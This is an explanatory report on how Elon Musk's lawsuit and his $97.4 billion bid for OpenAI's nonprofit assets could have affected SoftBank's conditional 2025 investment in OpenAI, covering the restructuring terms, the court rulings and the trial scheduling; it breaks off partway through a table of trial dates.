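# Elon Musk's lawsuit and bid as risks to OpenAI's 2025 SoftBank funding

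## What the SoftBank money depended on

On 31 March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Half of that sum depended on OpenAI reorganizing its finances by about the end of the year. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who by then owned a competitor, was suing to stop the reorganization. In February 2025 he had also led a $97.4 billion offer for the assets of the charity that controls OpenAI's business. Whether the lawsuit or the offer could have cost OpenAI the money depends largely on SoftBank's conditions, which were narrower than most press reports suggested.

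### OpenAI, Musk and the restructuring

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit), which Musk launched with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, according to OpenAI's *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (2024). Musk left the board in February 2018. In 2019 the nonprofit announced a capped-profit subsidiary so that outsiders could invest as well as donate. Investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above it went to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the subsidiary.

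Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that suit in June, and brought a broader one in federal court two months later. These dates come from the counterclaims (its own claims against Musk in the same case) that OpenAI (2025) filed in April 2025. Musk claims, among other things, that OpenAI broke a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated property only for the charitable purpose for which donors gave it. OpenAI denies this.

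On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced the restructuring that Musk wanted to stop. It planned to turn its capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has ordinary shares and whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. In this first version of the plan, the new corporation would run and control the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI said it needed the change to raise money, because investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. Musk calls the plan a "conversion" of the charity. OpenAI rejects that word because, it says, the nonprofit would continue to exist.

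### The terms of March 2025

SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out the main terms. The deal valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the investment and $300 billion with the full $40 billion added. SoftBank would pay $10 billion at the first closing, in April 2025, with no restructuring required. At the second closing, in December 2025, it would pay up to $30 billion if OpenAI had met what SoftBank called the Funding Conditions, and $10 billion if it had not.

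In return, SoftBank would get "convertible interest rights", because the capped-profit subsidiary had no ordinary shares to give. These rights would turn into preferred shares of a new company once OpenAI had met the Funding Conditions. The preferred shares carried a 1x liquidation preference, which meant that if someone bought the company or wound it up, SoftBank could recover the amount it had invested before ordinary shareholders received anything. The preferred shares would become common stock if the company listed on a stock market.

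The Funding Conditions essentially required only that OpenAI Global, the capped-profit subsidiary, complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 or, "in certain circumstances", early 2026. SoftBank did not publish what those circumstances were, so outsiders could not tell how flexible the deadline was.

An economic waterfall is the order in which a company's profits go to its different holders, and the limit on each holder's share. A recapitalization changes the holders' claims, for instance by swapping capped profit interests for shares. To see what is at stake in such a swap, suppose a company's profits go to one investor and one charity. The investor puts in $10 million, and its return is capped at five times that, or $50 million. If the company pays out $30 million over its life, the investor gets all of it and the charity gets nothing. If it pays out $500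 million, the investor gets $50 million and the charity gets the other $450 million.

Suppose the investor and the charity exchange these claims for ordinary shares, with 40 percent going to the investor and 60 percent to the charity. If the total payout is $500 million, the investor now receives $200 million and the charity $300 million. If it is $30 million, the investor receives only $12 million. The investor breaks even at a total payout of $125 million, because 40 percent of that equals the old $50 million cap. An investor who expects very large profits will therefore want the swap. The charity gives up its claim to everything above the cap, so whether it does well depends on how many shares it gets in exchange. A rival's offer for the nonprofit's assets could therefore matter to the restructuring, because it put a public price on what the nonprofit was about to exchange.

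OpenAI's real waterfall had more layers than this. When it created the subsidiary, OpenAI (2019) said that it negotiated each investor's cap in advance, that the first round was capped at 100 times the investment, and that it expected lower multiples later. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, quotes Altman as putting the cap in "single digits" by 2021. It also cites 2023 press reports that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double them in about four years. OpenAI had not confirmed that change. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told California's attorney general that the nonprofit held a capped stake in addition to its right to the remainder.

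### A recapitalization, not a loss of control

SoftBank's published condition required neither that the nonprofit give up control of the business nor that Musk's lawsuit be over. The contract may have included other conditions, because SoftBank published only a summary of the terms. *Toward the ASI Era*, a later SoftBank Group annual report, describes the second payment as subject to "certain closing conditions including the recapitalization", wording that allows for others. But the recapitalization is the only condition SoftBank named in either document.

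Reporters described the condition more loosely. Shortly before the signing, Singh's Reuters article, *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion*, said that OpenAI had to "transition to a for-profit company". CNBC's *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion* described OpenAI as restructuring into an "independent" for-profit company. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, cited a person familiar with the matter who expected the restructuring to free the business from the nonprofit. All three descriptions fit the December 2024 plan, which may be what their sources were describing.

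The difference mattered in May 2025, when OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. If SoftBank's money had depended on an independent for-profit company, that announcement would have put $20 billion in doubt. Under SoftBank's published condition, the announcement changed little, because the subsidiary could still become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI describes a recapitalization of the for-profit company with the nonprofit "retaining control". SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion in December 2025, after a restructuring along those lines.

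Musk could have put the $20 billion at risk only by stopping or delaying the exchange of capped interests for shares. If he had just forced OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in charge, which is much of what critics of the plan wanted, SoftBank would still have owed the full amount.

### Twenty billion dollars or ten

The press also disagreed about the size of the possible loss. Singh reported that SoftBank could cut the round to $20 billion, half its full size. CNBC reported that SoftBank's part could fall from $30 billion to $20 billion, which would reduce the round from $40 billion to $30 billion. The other investors' $10 billion would stay the same.

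Syndication, the passing of part of an investment commitment to other investors, explains most of the gap. SoftBank committed to the whole $40 billion but planned to pass $10 billion of it to co-investors. If OpenAI met the condition, each dollar from a co-investor would replace a dollar from SoftBank, and the total would stay at $40 billion. If OpenAI missed it, SoftBank Group specified that co-investors' money would not reduce the $10 billion SoftBank owed at the second closing. SoftBank would then be responsible for $20 billion across the two closings, and any money co-investors chose to add in December would be on top of that.

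Ghaffary reported that the first payment consisted of $7.5 billion from SoftBank and $2.5 billion from co-investors, and that the planned second payment of $30 billion would consist of $22.5 billion from SoftBank and $7.5 billion from co-investors.

| | Condition met | Condition missed |
|---|---|---|
| First closing, April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second closing, December 2025 | up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
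| Total under SoftBank's commitment | up to $40 billion | $20 billion |
| SoftBank's own money within that total | $30 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Whole round if co-investors paid a further $10 billion on top | does not apply | $30 billion |

On these figures, SoftBank's own outlay would have dropped to $17.5 billion. Press reports put it at $20 billion, but they seem to count the whole first payment as SoftBank's. OpenAI would have lost the guarantee on $20 billion of promised money and might have recovered around half of that from others.

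It is hard to judge how likely that recovery was. Co-investors eventually put in $11 billion, more than planned, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). But they were investing in a company that had already restructured, so this is weak evidence of what they would have put in if it had failed to restructure. SoftBank might also have paid in full even if OpenAI missed the deadline. Ghaffary's source described the reduction as an option for SoftBank, so a missed deadline would presumably have put SoftBank in a strong position to renegotiate.

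### An older deadline

Earlier investors had also tied their money to the restructuring. In September 2024, while OpenAI was arranging its previous round, Reuters' *OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024) reported that investors would receive convertible notes and that the valuation would depend on OpenAI removing its profit cap. The round closed in October at $6.6 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming reports, OpenAI details plans to turn into a for-profit company* (2024) reported that the round's investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not reorganize within two years. That put their deadline in about October 2026, roughly nine months after SoftBank's.

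In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI told the court that investors in its latest rounds had insisted on conditions in case it failed to simplify its capital structure. Some would be released from certain funding commitments, and some could redeem their investment with interest. The release from commitments matches the SoftBank agreement, and the redemption matches the October 2024 round. A month later, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to take part at all because of the existing structure.

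SoftBank's own terms support OpenAI's main claim that its funding depended on the restructuring, though OpenAI also had a reason to stress this, since a large threatened loss helped its case against Musk and its case for approval. Without the restructuring, OpenAI could have lost $20 billion in promised money and faced refund claims of up to $6.6 billion plus interest across the two rounds.

### Who could stop or delay the restructuring

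The SoftBank money depended partly on whether a federal court would block OpenAI's restructuring. In November 2024 Musk asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that forbids an action until the court has decided the case. The judge refused on 4 March 2025, about four weeks before SoftBank signed. The lawsuit continued, so the court could still block the restructuring later.

**The attorneys general of Delaware and California.** OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law has the attorney general represent a charity's beneficiaries. For OpenAI, these are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice noted in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 and disclosed it in a brief to the court weighing Musk's request, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses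 Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). California law makes its attorney general, Rob Bonta, responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that operate in California. Khari Johnson of the news site CalMatters reported that Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI on 6 December 2024 to ask about the restructuring plan, the value of the nonprofit's assets and any transfer of them.

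Musk could try to influence both reviews, though he had no vote in either. According to OpenAI, he sent the two attorneys general several letters urging them to make the nonprofit auction its assets.

Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and in May 2025 it was still the biggest holdout among the investors, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Microsoft Is Key Holdout for OpenAI Restructuring Plan* (2025). It wanted to be sure that the new structure protected its investment. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an essay from October 2025, counts Microsoft among the parties that could block the restructuring. Musk had named Microsoft as a defendant in his lawsuit, but he had no part in its commercial negotiation with OpenAI, which could have run past SoftBank's deadline even if he had done nothing.

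## The $97.4 billion bid and OpenAI's countersuit over it

On 10 February 2025, seven weeks before SoftBank signed, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97.375 billion. The board refused within four days. The bid could still have affected the funding, because state regulators would judge whether the nonprofit got enough shares in the restructuring.

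### The letter and the refusal

Musk signed the four-page letter with a group of investors, including his own company xAI and at least six investment firms, among them Baron Capital Group and Valor Management. Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline for $97.4 billion ‘all cash’ OpenAI* that they expected to pay entirely in cash and that the purchase did not depend on borrowing from third parties. They first wanted access to OpenAI's books, records, facilities and some of its staff, and to examine its financial projections in detail. The offer would expire on 10 May, or sooner if OpenAI declined in writing.

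The buyers said they had based the price on OpenAI's past results and the projections available to them, and that the final figure would depend on negotiation. Musk's lawyer said the group would match or beat any higher bid.

Two days after Musk sent the letter, his lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if the board preserved the charity's mission and halted the "conversion", according to *Elon Musk says he’ll withdraw his $97 billion bid* (Botros, 2025). Accepting would have hurt OpenAI more than the bid did, since its investors wanted the restructuring and half of the SoftBank money would soon depend on it. The offer suggests that Musk cared more about stopping the restructuring than about owning the assets. It also fits his stated view that the charity should not be for sale, but that it should get a full price if it was.

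Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, turned the bid down on X, Musk's social network, on the day it became public. He offered to buy the network, under its old name of Twitter, for $9.74 billion, a tenth of Musk's figure. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk’s $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems*, reported that he also told staff the board had no interest in the "supposed 'bid'" and told CNBC that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor. The board rejected the bid unanimously on 14 February 2025. (OpenAI's countersuit misprints the year as 2024.)

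### How a refused bid could raise the price

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* that Musk was trying to set a minimum price for the control of the business and the profits above the investors' caps that the nonprofit would give up. Experts had told Lovely that regulators would mainly ask whether the nonprofit got fair compensation, and that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could each void the deal. If the board accepted much less than $97.4 billion from OpenAI's own investors, it would have to explain why.

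Before the bid, outsiders had only leaked figures for what the nonprofit would receive. Lovely cited an October 2024 report that it would get at least 25 percent of the new company, a stake then worth $37.5 billion, and a January 2025 report that it might get only around $30 billion. Musk offered about 2.6 times the first amount and more than three times the second.

Some of that gap reflects OpenAI's rising value. The $37.5 billion figure assumed a company worth $150 billion. By February OpenAI was discussing a valuation of up to $300 billion, at which a 25 percent stake would be worth $75 billion. Musk's $97.375 billion bid was about 32 percent of $300 billion, which implied that the nonprofit should get about 30 percent more than the value of a 25 percent stake. If the nonprofit was instead about to receive $30 billion, or 10 percent of $300 billion, the bid implied that it should get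 more than three times as much.

Lovely also estimated what control of OpenAI might be worth. Buyers who want control of a company usually pay more than the price of an ordinary stake, and the extra is called a control premium. Lovely put this premium at 20 to 30 percent in typical cases and up to 70 percent of a company's value in extreme ones. Taking 20 to 70 percent of $300 billion gives Lovely's range of $60–210 billion.

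The top of this range depends on the extreme case. Typical premiums give $60–90 billion, a little under Musk's bid. The comparison is also inexact, because Lovely took Musk to be bidding for both control and the profits above the caps, while the premium covers control alone. The percentages also fit OpenAI poorly, since they come from sales in which a buyer gets control by buying shares, whereas the nonprofit had control through OpenAI's legal structure, whatever its share of the profits.

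Some people doubted that anyone could put a price on control of OpenAI. Michael Dorff, who directs a law and business institute at UCLA, told Lovely that it might be worth "almost infinite amounts of money" if artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) arrived within five years. Encode, an advocacy group that supported Musk's position in court, called control a "priceless" charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price, which implies that $97.4 billion was also too low.

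OpenAI removed much of this problem in May 2025, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Nobody then had to pay the nonprofit a premium for control, and regulators mainly had to value the exchange of profit claims for shares. The nonprofit eventually received about 26 percent of the company, a smaller share than the bid had implied.

### Who would have paid for a larger stake

If regulators had treated the bid as a fair price and insisted on a larger stake for the nonprofit, SoftBank's stake would not have shrunk, provided its entry price was fixed. Its group was to invest $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, or 13.3 percent of the company. The nonprofit and the existing holders (Microsoft, earlier investors and employees) would have divided the remaining 86.7 percent, so any extra shares for the nonprofit would have come from those holders.

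The table shows three possible divisions. It is an illustration only, and it treats all shares as equal, which they were not.

| Basis for the nonprofit's stake | Nonprofit | SoftBank's group | Existing holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $30 billion reported in January 2025 | $30 billion (10%) | $40 billion (13.3%) | $230 billion (76.7%) |
| 25 percent of the company | $75 billion (25%) | $40 billion (13.3%) | $185 billion (61.7%) |
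| Musk's bid | $97.4 billion (32.5%) | $40 billion (13.3%) | $162.6 billion (54.2%) |

Raising the nonprofit's stake from 25 percent to a level that matched the bid would have cost the existing holders about $22 billion, or 12 percent of their holdings. If they had expected the nonprofit to get only $30 billion, they would have lost about $67 billion, or 29 percent.

SoftBank therefore had little direct reason to object to a larger stake for the nonprofit. Microsoft and the other existing holders did, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement. If the regulators had asked for more shares for the nonprofit late in 2025, OpenAI would have had to reopen negotiations with these holders as SoftBank's deadline approached. This seems the most plausible way the bid could have put the $20 billion at risk.

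Lovely's longer-term worry was that every dollar given to the nonprofit was one OpenAI could not offer to future funders. This is only partly true, because a company can issue new shares whenever its owners will accept smaller percentages. But existing holders who had just given up a large stake to the nonprofit might have been less willing to accept a further reduction.

### Whether the board had to take the best price

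The main argument against the price floor, which Nolan made the day after the bid, is that a charity's board need not sell to the highest bidder. An ordinary company's board may have to get the best price for its shareholders, but OpenAI's board owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. The directors could refuse any sum if they thought Musk's ownership would harm that mission.

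This defense of the refusal seems right, but it does not settle what the nonprofit should have received in the restructuring. A museum may refuse to sell a painting to someone who would damage it, but if it then trades the painting to its own patrons for a third of the sum it turned down, it still has to justify the trade. Nolan drew the same distinction and warned that California could block the restructuring if it found the nonprofit's compensation too low in light of Musk's bid.

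OpenAI would have had decent answers for the regulators. The buyers had not inspected the business, and they had left the final price open. A competitor might also pay extra for the chance to weaken OpenAI, so its offer would be a poor guide to what the assets are worth to anyone else. The nonprofit would get shares that could rise in value, while Musk offered a fixed amount of cash. The bid was therefore fairly weak evidence about the price, and the regulators had no obligation to adopt it.

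### What happened to the SoftBank talks

Press coverage in February focused on this valuation problem. Botros cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the offer could make the board rethink how it valued the nonprofit, and therefore the size of its stake. Two other outlets linked the bid directly to fundraising, in passages that OpenAI later quoted in its countersuit. *The Information* wrote that the prospect of Musk dominating OpenAI could frighten potential investors and raise its cost of capital. *The Economist* described the bid as an attempt to derail the company's fundraising.

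The signed deal is a better guide than these predictions, and it looks much like the one under discussion when Musk made the bid. On 11 February, Nolan described talks to raise up to $40 billion at a valuation of up to $300 billion. SoftBank, which knew about the bid, agreed to both figures on 31 March.

Investors who funded OpenAI in October 2024, four months before Musk's bid, reserved the right to ask for their money back if the company failed to restructure. SoftBank's similar caution therefore needs no special explanation, though it may have asked for stricter conditions because of Musk.

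### The countersuit and its evidence

OpenAI filed its counterclaims on 9 April 2025, nine days after the SoftBank agreement. It accused Musk and xAI of making a "sham bid" to disrupt OpenAI's fundraising and restructuring.

OpenAI pointed out that the letter included no evidence of financing. It said none of the investors had examined the business, and it had never given them the projections they cited as a basis for the price. Many of the investors were close associates of Musk with large stakes in his companies. Musk's lawyer had given the letter to the *Wall Street Journal* before it reached the board. The timing looked deliberate to OpenAI because the court had heard Musk's request for an injunction six days earlier and had not yet ruled. The board was also discussing the restructuring with both attorneys general at the time, which added to OpenAI's suspicion.

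OpenAI emphasized a CNBC interview with Ron Baron, the investor behind Baron Capital Group, who said he had committed only $5 million, about 0.005 percent of the price. By OpenAI's account, he also suggested that the bid's purpose was to obtain "discovery", the legal process for getting an opponent's documents, and to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. If that account is fair, it is damaging, because the letter did ask for wide access to OpenAI's records. But Baron was one of several investors and admitted he had done little work on the bid, so he may not have known what Musk intended.

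Other parts of the evidence are weaker. OpenAI claimed that the price was a joking reference to 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward*, but the offer was for $97.375 billion, which matches the number in the name only after rounding. The lack of proof of financing is also ambiguous, because a letter of intent is an early step and the buyers had left the terms open.

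In August 2025, OpenAI told the court that Musk had discussed financing or investment for the bid with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who did not join, CTV News reported. OpenAI said it had learned this from Musk's sworn answers. The discussions support OpenAI's suspicion that Musk did not have all the money lined up. They also somewhat weaken the idea that the bid was purely for show, since someone who never meant to buy would have less reason to look for partners.

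### The harm OpenAI alleged

OpenAI brought two claims. Under California's unfair competition law, it argued that the bid was fraudulent because it misled the public about Musk's intentions, and unfair because it aimed to weaken a competitor. It also alleged tortious interference with prospective economic advantage, which means wrongfully and knowingly disrupting a business relationship that would probably have benefited the plaintiff. This claim covered OpenAI's relationships with investors, employees and customers.

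OpenAI alleged only modest concrete harm in the filing. It said that it had to pay for legal and financial analyses of the bid, and that its board and senior employees spent time on it. It also said the bid had "caused confusion" about the value of the nonprofit's assets and had made its relationships with investors "more costly and burdensome". OpenAI claimed only that the bid "may ultimately" raise its cost of capital, which is the harm that matters most for the SoftBank funding.

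OpenAI did not name any investor who had withdrawn, invested less or demanded worse terms because of Musk. The countersuit mentions SoftBank only in a passage about Stargate, a data center venture SoftBank had announced with OpenAI and Oracle in January. OpenAI alleged that Musk had privately urged investors to stay out of Stargate, but did not say that any had done so.

OpenAI also did not blame Musk for the conditions its investors had imposed, which it attributed elsewhere in the filing to its own unusual capital structure. This suggests that the bid did not worsen SoftBank's terms, because OpenAI had just finished negotiating with SoftBank and had good reason to tell the court if the bid had done so.

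The omission is not conclusive. A company does not have to present all its evidence when it first makes a claim, and OpenAI left the amount of damages for the trial. It may also have wanted to keep its negotiations confidential, or to avoid alarming investors by admitting that Musk had scared some of them. Still, the filing suggests that OpenAI feared for its future funding but had so far lost mostly time and advisers' fees.

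The remedies OpenAI asked for fit that reading. It wanted restitution, damages and punitive damages, along with preliminary and permanent orders against further interference. The orders might have mattered more to OpenAI than the money, because a second bid in late 2025 could have arrived just as regulators were settling the nonprofit's stake.

### Musk's reply and the court's ruling

Marc Toberoff, Musk's lawyer, replied that the board would have seen how serious the bid was if it had "genuinely considered" it. He called it "telling" that OpenAI regarded having to pay fair market value for the assets as interference with its business, as Newsday (2025) reported. Toberoff had a point, since OpenAI complained that Musk had raised the floor for the nonprofit's valuation, and a higher floor hurts OpenAI only if it would otherwise have paid less. OpenAI answered that the figure was artificial,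 so the dispute again depends on whether Musk's group really meant to buy.

In May 2025 Musk asked the court to dismiss the counterclaims. According to MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025), his lawyers argued that the law protected his communications with government officials and OpenAI's lawyers. They relied on the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which shields people who petition the government, and on California's litigation privilege, which covers statements connected to a court case. Reuters reported that OpenAI responded that the motion had "no grounding in facts" and asked the court to include its claims in the expedited trial.

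Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled for OpenAI on 12 August 2025. She found that the litigation privilege did not cover Musk's promotion of the bid in the media because it was too far removed from his advocacy in court, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). Swift's *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (2025) reports that both of OpenAI's claims survived. The judge also threw out Musk's racketeering claims. At this stage a court asks only whether the allegations would amount to a valid claim if true, so the ruling did not establish that the bid was a sham.

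It is unclear what has happened to the counterclaims since then. The spring 2026 trial dealt with Musk's case, which he had cut from 26 claims to two (Fortune, 2026). The jury found on 18 May that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not require the jury to decide whether Musk had ever intended to buy the nonprofit's assets.

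## The request to block the restructuring and the date of the trial

A court order blocking the restructuring would have been the most direct way for Musk to cost OpenAI the SoftBank money. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to issue one on 4 March 2025, but she thought either side might win on Musk's main claim and offered an early trial on it. The risk to the funding then depended largely on the trial date.

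### The four requests

Musk made the request together with xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), they wanted the judge to forbid four things until the case was over:

- making or enforcing agreements not to invest in OpenAI's competitors, such as xAI
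- sharing board members with Microsoft, or benefiting from sensitive information obtained that way
- furthering the "conversion" of the nonprofit, or transferring any material assets that it or its subsidiaries held
- causing the nonprofit to do business with any entity in which a defendant had a material financial interest

The third request was to block the restructuring. The fourth was probably broad enough to cover it too, because Microsoft was a defendant and would own part of the new company. At a three-hour hearing on 4 February, Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, that his wording "would effectively have me running the business", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025).

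The antitrust request failed for lack of evidence. xAI relied mainly on three news articles and could not produce a statement from any investor. Altman said under oath that OpenAI had told some investors only that they would lose access to its confidential information if they made active investments in competitors. xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, so it had little basis for arguing that OpenAI had cut it off from funding.

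The request about shared board members came too late. Reid Hoffman, who also sat on Microsoft's board, had left OpenAI's board in March 2023, and a Microsoft employee had given up a non-voting seat there in July 2024. Musk did not raise the claim until November 2024, when the boards no longer overlapped. The self-dealing request failed because California law lets only certain people sue a charity on those grounds, such as its current directors, officers and members. Musk and Zilis no longer held any of these positions. They had asked California's attorney general for permission to sue, but he had not replied.

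### Whether Musk's donations created a trust

That left the restructuring itself. To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must normally show four things:

- they are likely to win the case
- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of equities, meaning the hardship to each side, favors them
- the order would be in the public interest

In federal courts in California, a plaintiff who can't show likely success can still get a preliminary injunction by raising "serious questions" about who should win, if denying the injunction would hurt the plaintiff much more than granting it would hurt the defendant. The plaintiff must also meet the other two conditions.

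Musk claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, which the restructuring would breach. Nobody disputed that he had given more than $44 million, but he had no contract or gift document setting out terms. When the judge asked about this at the hearing, Toberoff argued that Musk and Altman had been close, that they had exchanged emails and texts about the money, and that Musk had been clear he would not invest in a for-profit company. She replied that she understood the argument, but that it was "a lot of money to do on a handshake".

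The emails do give Musk some support. In June 2015 Altman sent him plans for OpenAI that included making it a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In September 2017, annoyed by what he saw as moves toward a for-profit company, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others had made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

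The 2017 exchange is the stronger of the two because Musk explicitly tied his money to the structure. But it is not obvious that Altman promised anything by saying he was enthusiastic. Geeta Kohli Tewari, who teaches business law at Delaware Law School, asked in an interview with Fortune whether Altman's reply gave Musk a valid claim or was an "illusory promise" (Meyer, 2025, *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*). OpenAI also had evidence implying that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

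Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had solicited the donations on these terms. She called the emails "highly suggestive" but found that they did not meet the high standard for an injunction. She considered Musk's chance of winning "a toss-up", so she denied the request.

### What would follow if there was a trust

The judge said the other three parts of the test depended on whether a trust existed. If one did, preventing a breach would be in the public interest. She cited the nonprofit's founding certificates, under which it was "organized exclusively" for charitable or educational purposes and not for anyone's private gain.

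The judge wrote that the balance of equities would also "certainly tip" toward Musk. Altman and Greg Brockman had committed not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, and she saw nothing unfair in keeping its structure unchanged, provided the case moved quickly.

The judge also agreed that irreparable harm occurs when "the public's money" pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. The idea is that donors deduct their gifts from their taxes, so the public bears part of the cost. At the hearing, she had called it "a stretch" to claim irreparable harm in a case of "billionaires versus billionaires", but she was responding to an argument about xAI losing investors.

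Her reasoning about tax deductions puzzled some readers. In *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous blogger who is not a lawyer pointed out that irreparable harm usually means harm that money cannot fix, while misused tax deductions seem to be about money. The blogger also quoted Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law expert, who said this part of the order did not really make sense to her.

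These findings brought Musk close to an injunction. A toss-up seems like a "serious question", and under the more lenient version of the test, strong findings on the other points might have made up for it. Gonzalez Rogers described that version in her order but did not apply it separately to this claim, presumably because she thought the other findings could not make up for doubt about the trust's existence, which they all assumed.

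Musk's own bid made an injunction somewhat harder to get. OpenAI sent the court his $97.4 billion offer three days after he made it, arguing that he could not oppose any transfer of OpenAI's assets while trying to buy them. His lawyers called the letter "entirely irrelevant". In a footnote, the judge wrote that she did not need to consider it, because Musk had already failed to meet his burden, "although it does undermine the claim of irreparable harm".

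### Who won

The Washington Times (2025) reported that lawyers for both sides said they were pleased with the decision. OpenAI (2025) welcomed it as a rejection of Musk's "latest attempt to slow down OpenAI for his personal benefit". In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, read it as more of a warning. He said the judge seemed to think there "might well be" both a charitable trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but she needed more evidence.

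Garrison Lovely, the journalist who had analyzed the bid, thought the judge had stopped just short of granting an injunction because she doubted Musk's standing, or legal right to bring the claim. In his reading, she went out of her way to signal that the claim could succeed if someone with clear standing brought it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have that standing.

The blogger disagreed, and the order supports that view. In another footnote, Gonzalez Rogers found Musk's standing "sufficient as a settlor" (someone who puts property into a trust) for this motion, and she refused to dismiss the claim for lack of standing. Her doubt was about whether the trust existed. Lovely's mistake is understandable because the two issues overlap. If Musk never created a trust, he is not a settlor, and Meyer reported that he would then have no standing.

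This weakens Lovely's argument about the attorneys general, since they could not have removed that doubt by bringing Musk's claim themselves, but they had other grounds. Delaware's attorney general had told the court that she was reviewing whether the plan fit the nonprofit's charitable purpose, and that she would seek an injunction if necessary. Her case would have rested on the nonprofit's founding documents and its directors' duties, so it would not have needed Musk's emails. The attorneys general were a serious threat to the restructuring, as Lovely believed, but they could learn less about their chances from the order than he thought.

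Kohli Tewari was more skeptical of Musk's position. She told Fortune that a donor without a binding contract "cannot control a nonprofit's choice" to become a for-profit, any more than a parent can choose a grown child's career. That seems right for an ordinary donation, but it does not settle this case, because the judge had left open whether the emails were binding. Kohli Tewari called that the "billion-dollar question".

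Michael Dorff, the UCLA law expert, called the ruling "a big win" for Musk because the pending trial was "a pretty big impediment" to going ahead. If the directors restructured OpenAI and a court later found this illegal, they could be personally liable. The lawsuit could therefore have delayed the restructuring even without an injunction, since cautious directors might have waited for the verdict, though OpenAI's did not.

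### Why the trial date mattered

Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California offered to try the trust claim, and possibly the related contract claims, in fall 2025 if the rest of the case was postponed. The court did not expect the full case to be ready until 2027 or 2028. A fall trial would have posed the greatest risk to the SoftBank funding because a loss in October or November would have left OpenAI only weeks to appeal or renegotiate with SoftBank before the year-end deadline.

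*OpenAI and Musk agree to fast tracked trial over for-profit shift* (Tong and Nair, 2025) reported that on 14 March the two sides jointly proposed a slightly later trial, in December. They put off the question of whether a jury or the judge would decide the case. The proposal still stood when SoftBank signed on 31 March, so at that point the proposed trial and SoftBank's second payment were both due in December.

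Four days later, on 4 April, the judge set the trial for 16 March 2026, about eleven weeks after the end of 2025. Tong (2025), in *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year*, reported that a jury would hear the case. Both sides accepted the later date, according to McKay's *Musk v. OpenAI Legal Battle Pushed to 2026*. OpenAI's lawyer told the judge "we're happy to accommodate more time" for expert testimony. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Judge's ruling gives Musk green light to press forward*, the parties also had to exchange tens of thousands of documents and question dozens of witnesses. Toberoff may not have minded the later date, since in February he had suggested a trial in late 2026 or early 2027.

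The start date then slipped twice more. By May 2025 it was 30 March 2026. In January 2026, when the judge refused to end the case without a trial, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) gave it as late April.

| Date | Who | Proposed or chosen start of trial |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | Musk's lawyer | late 2026 or early 2027 |
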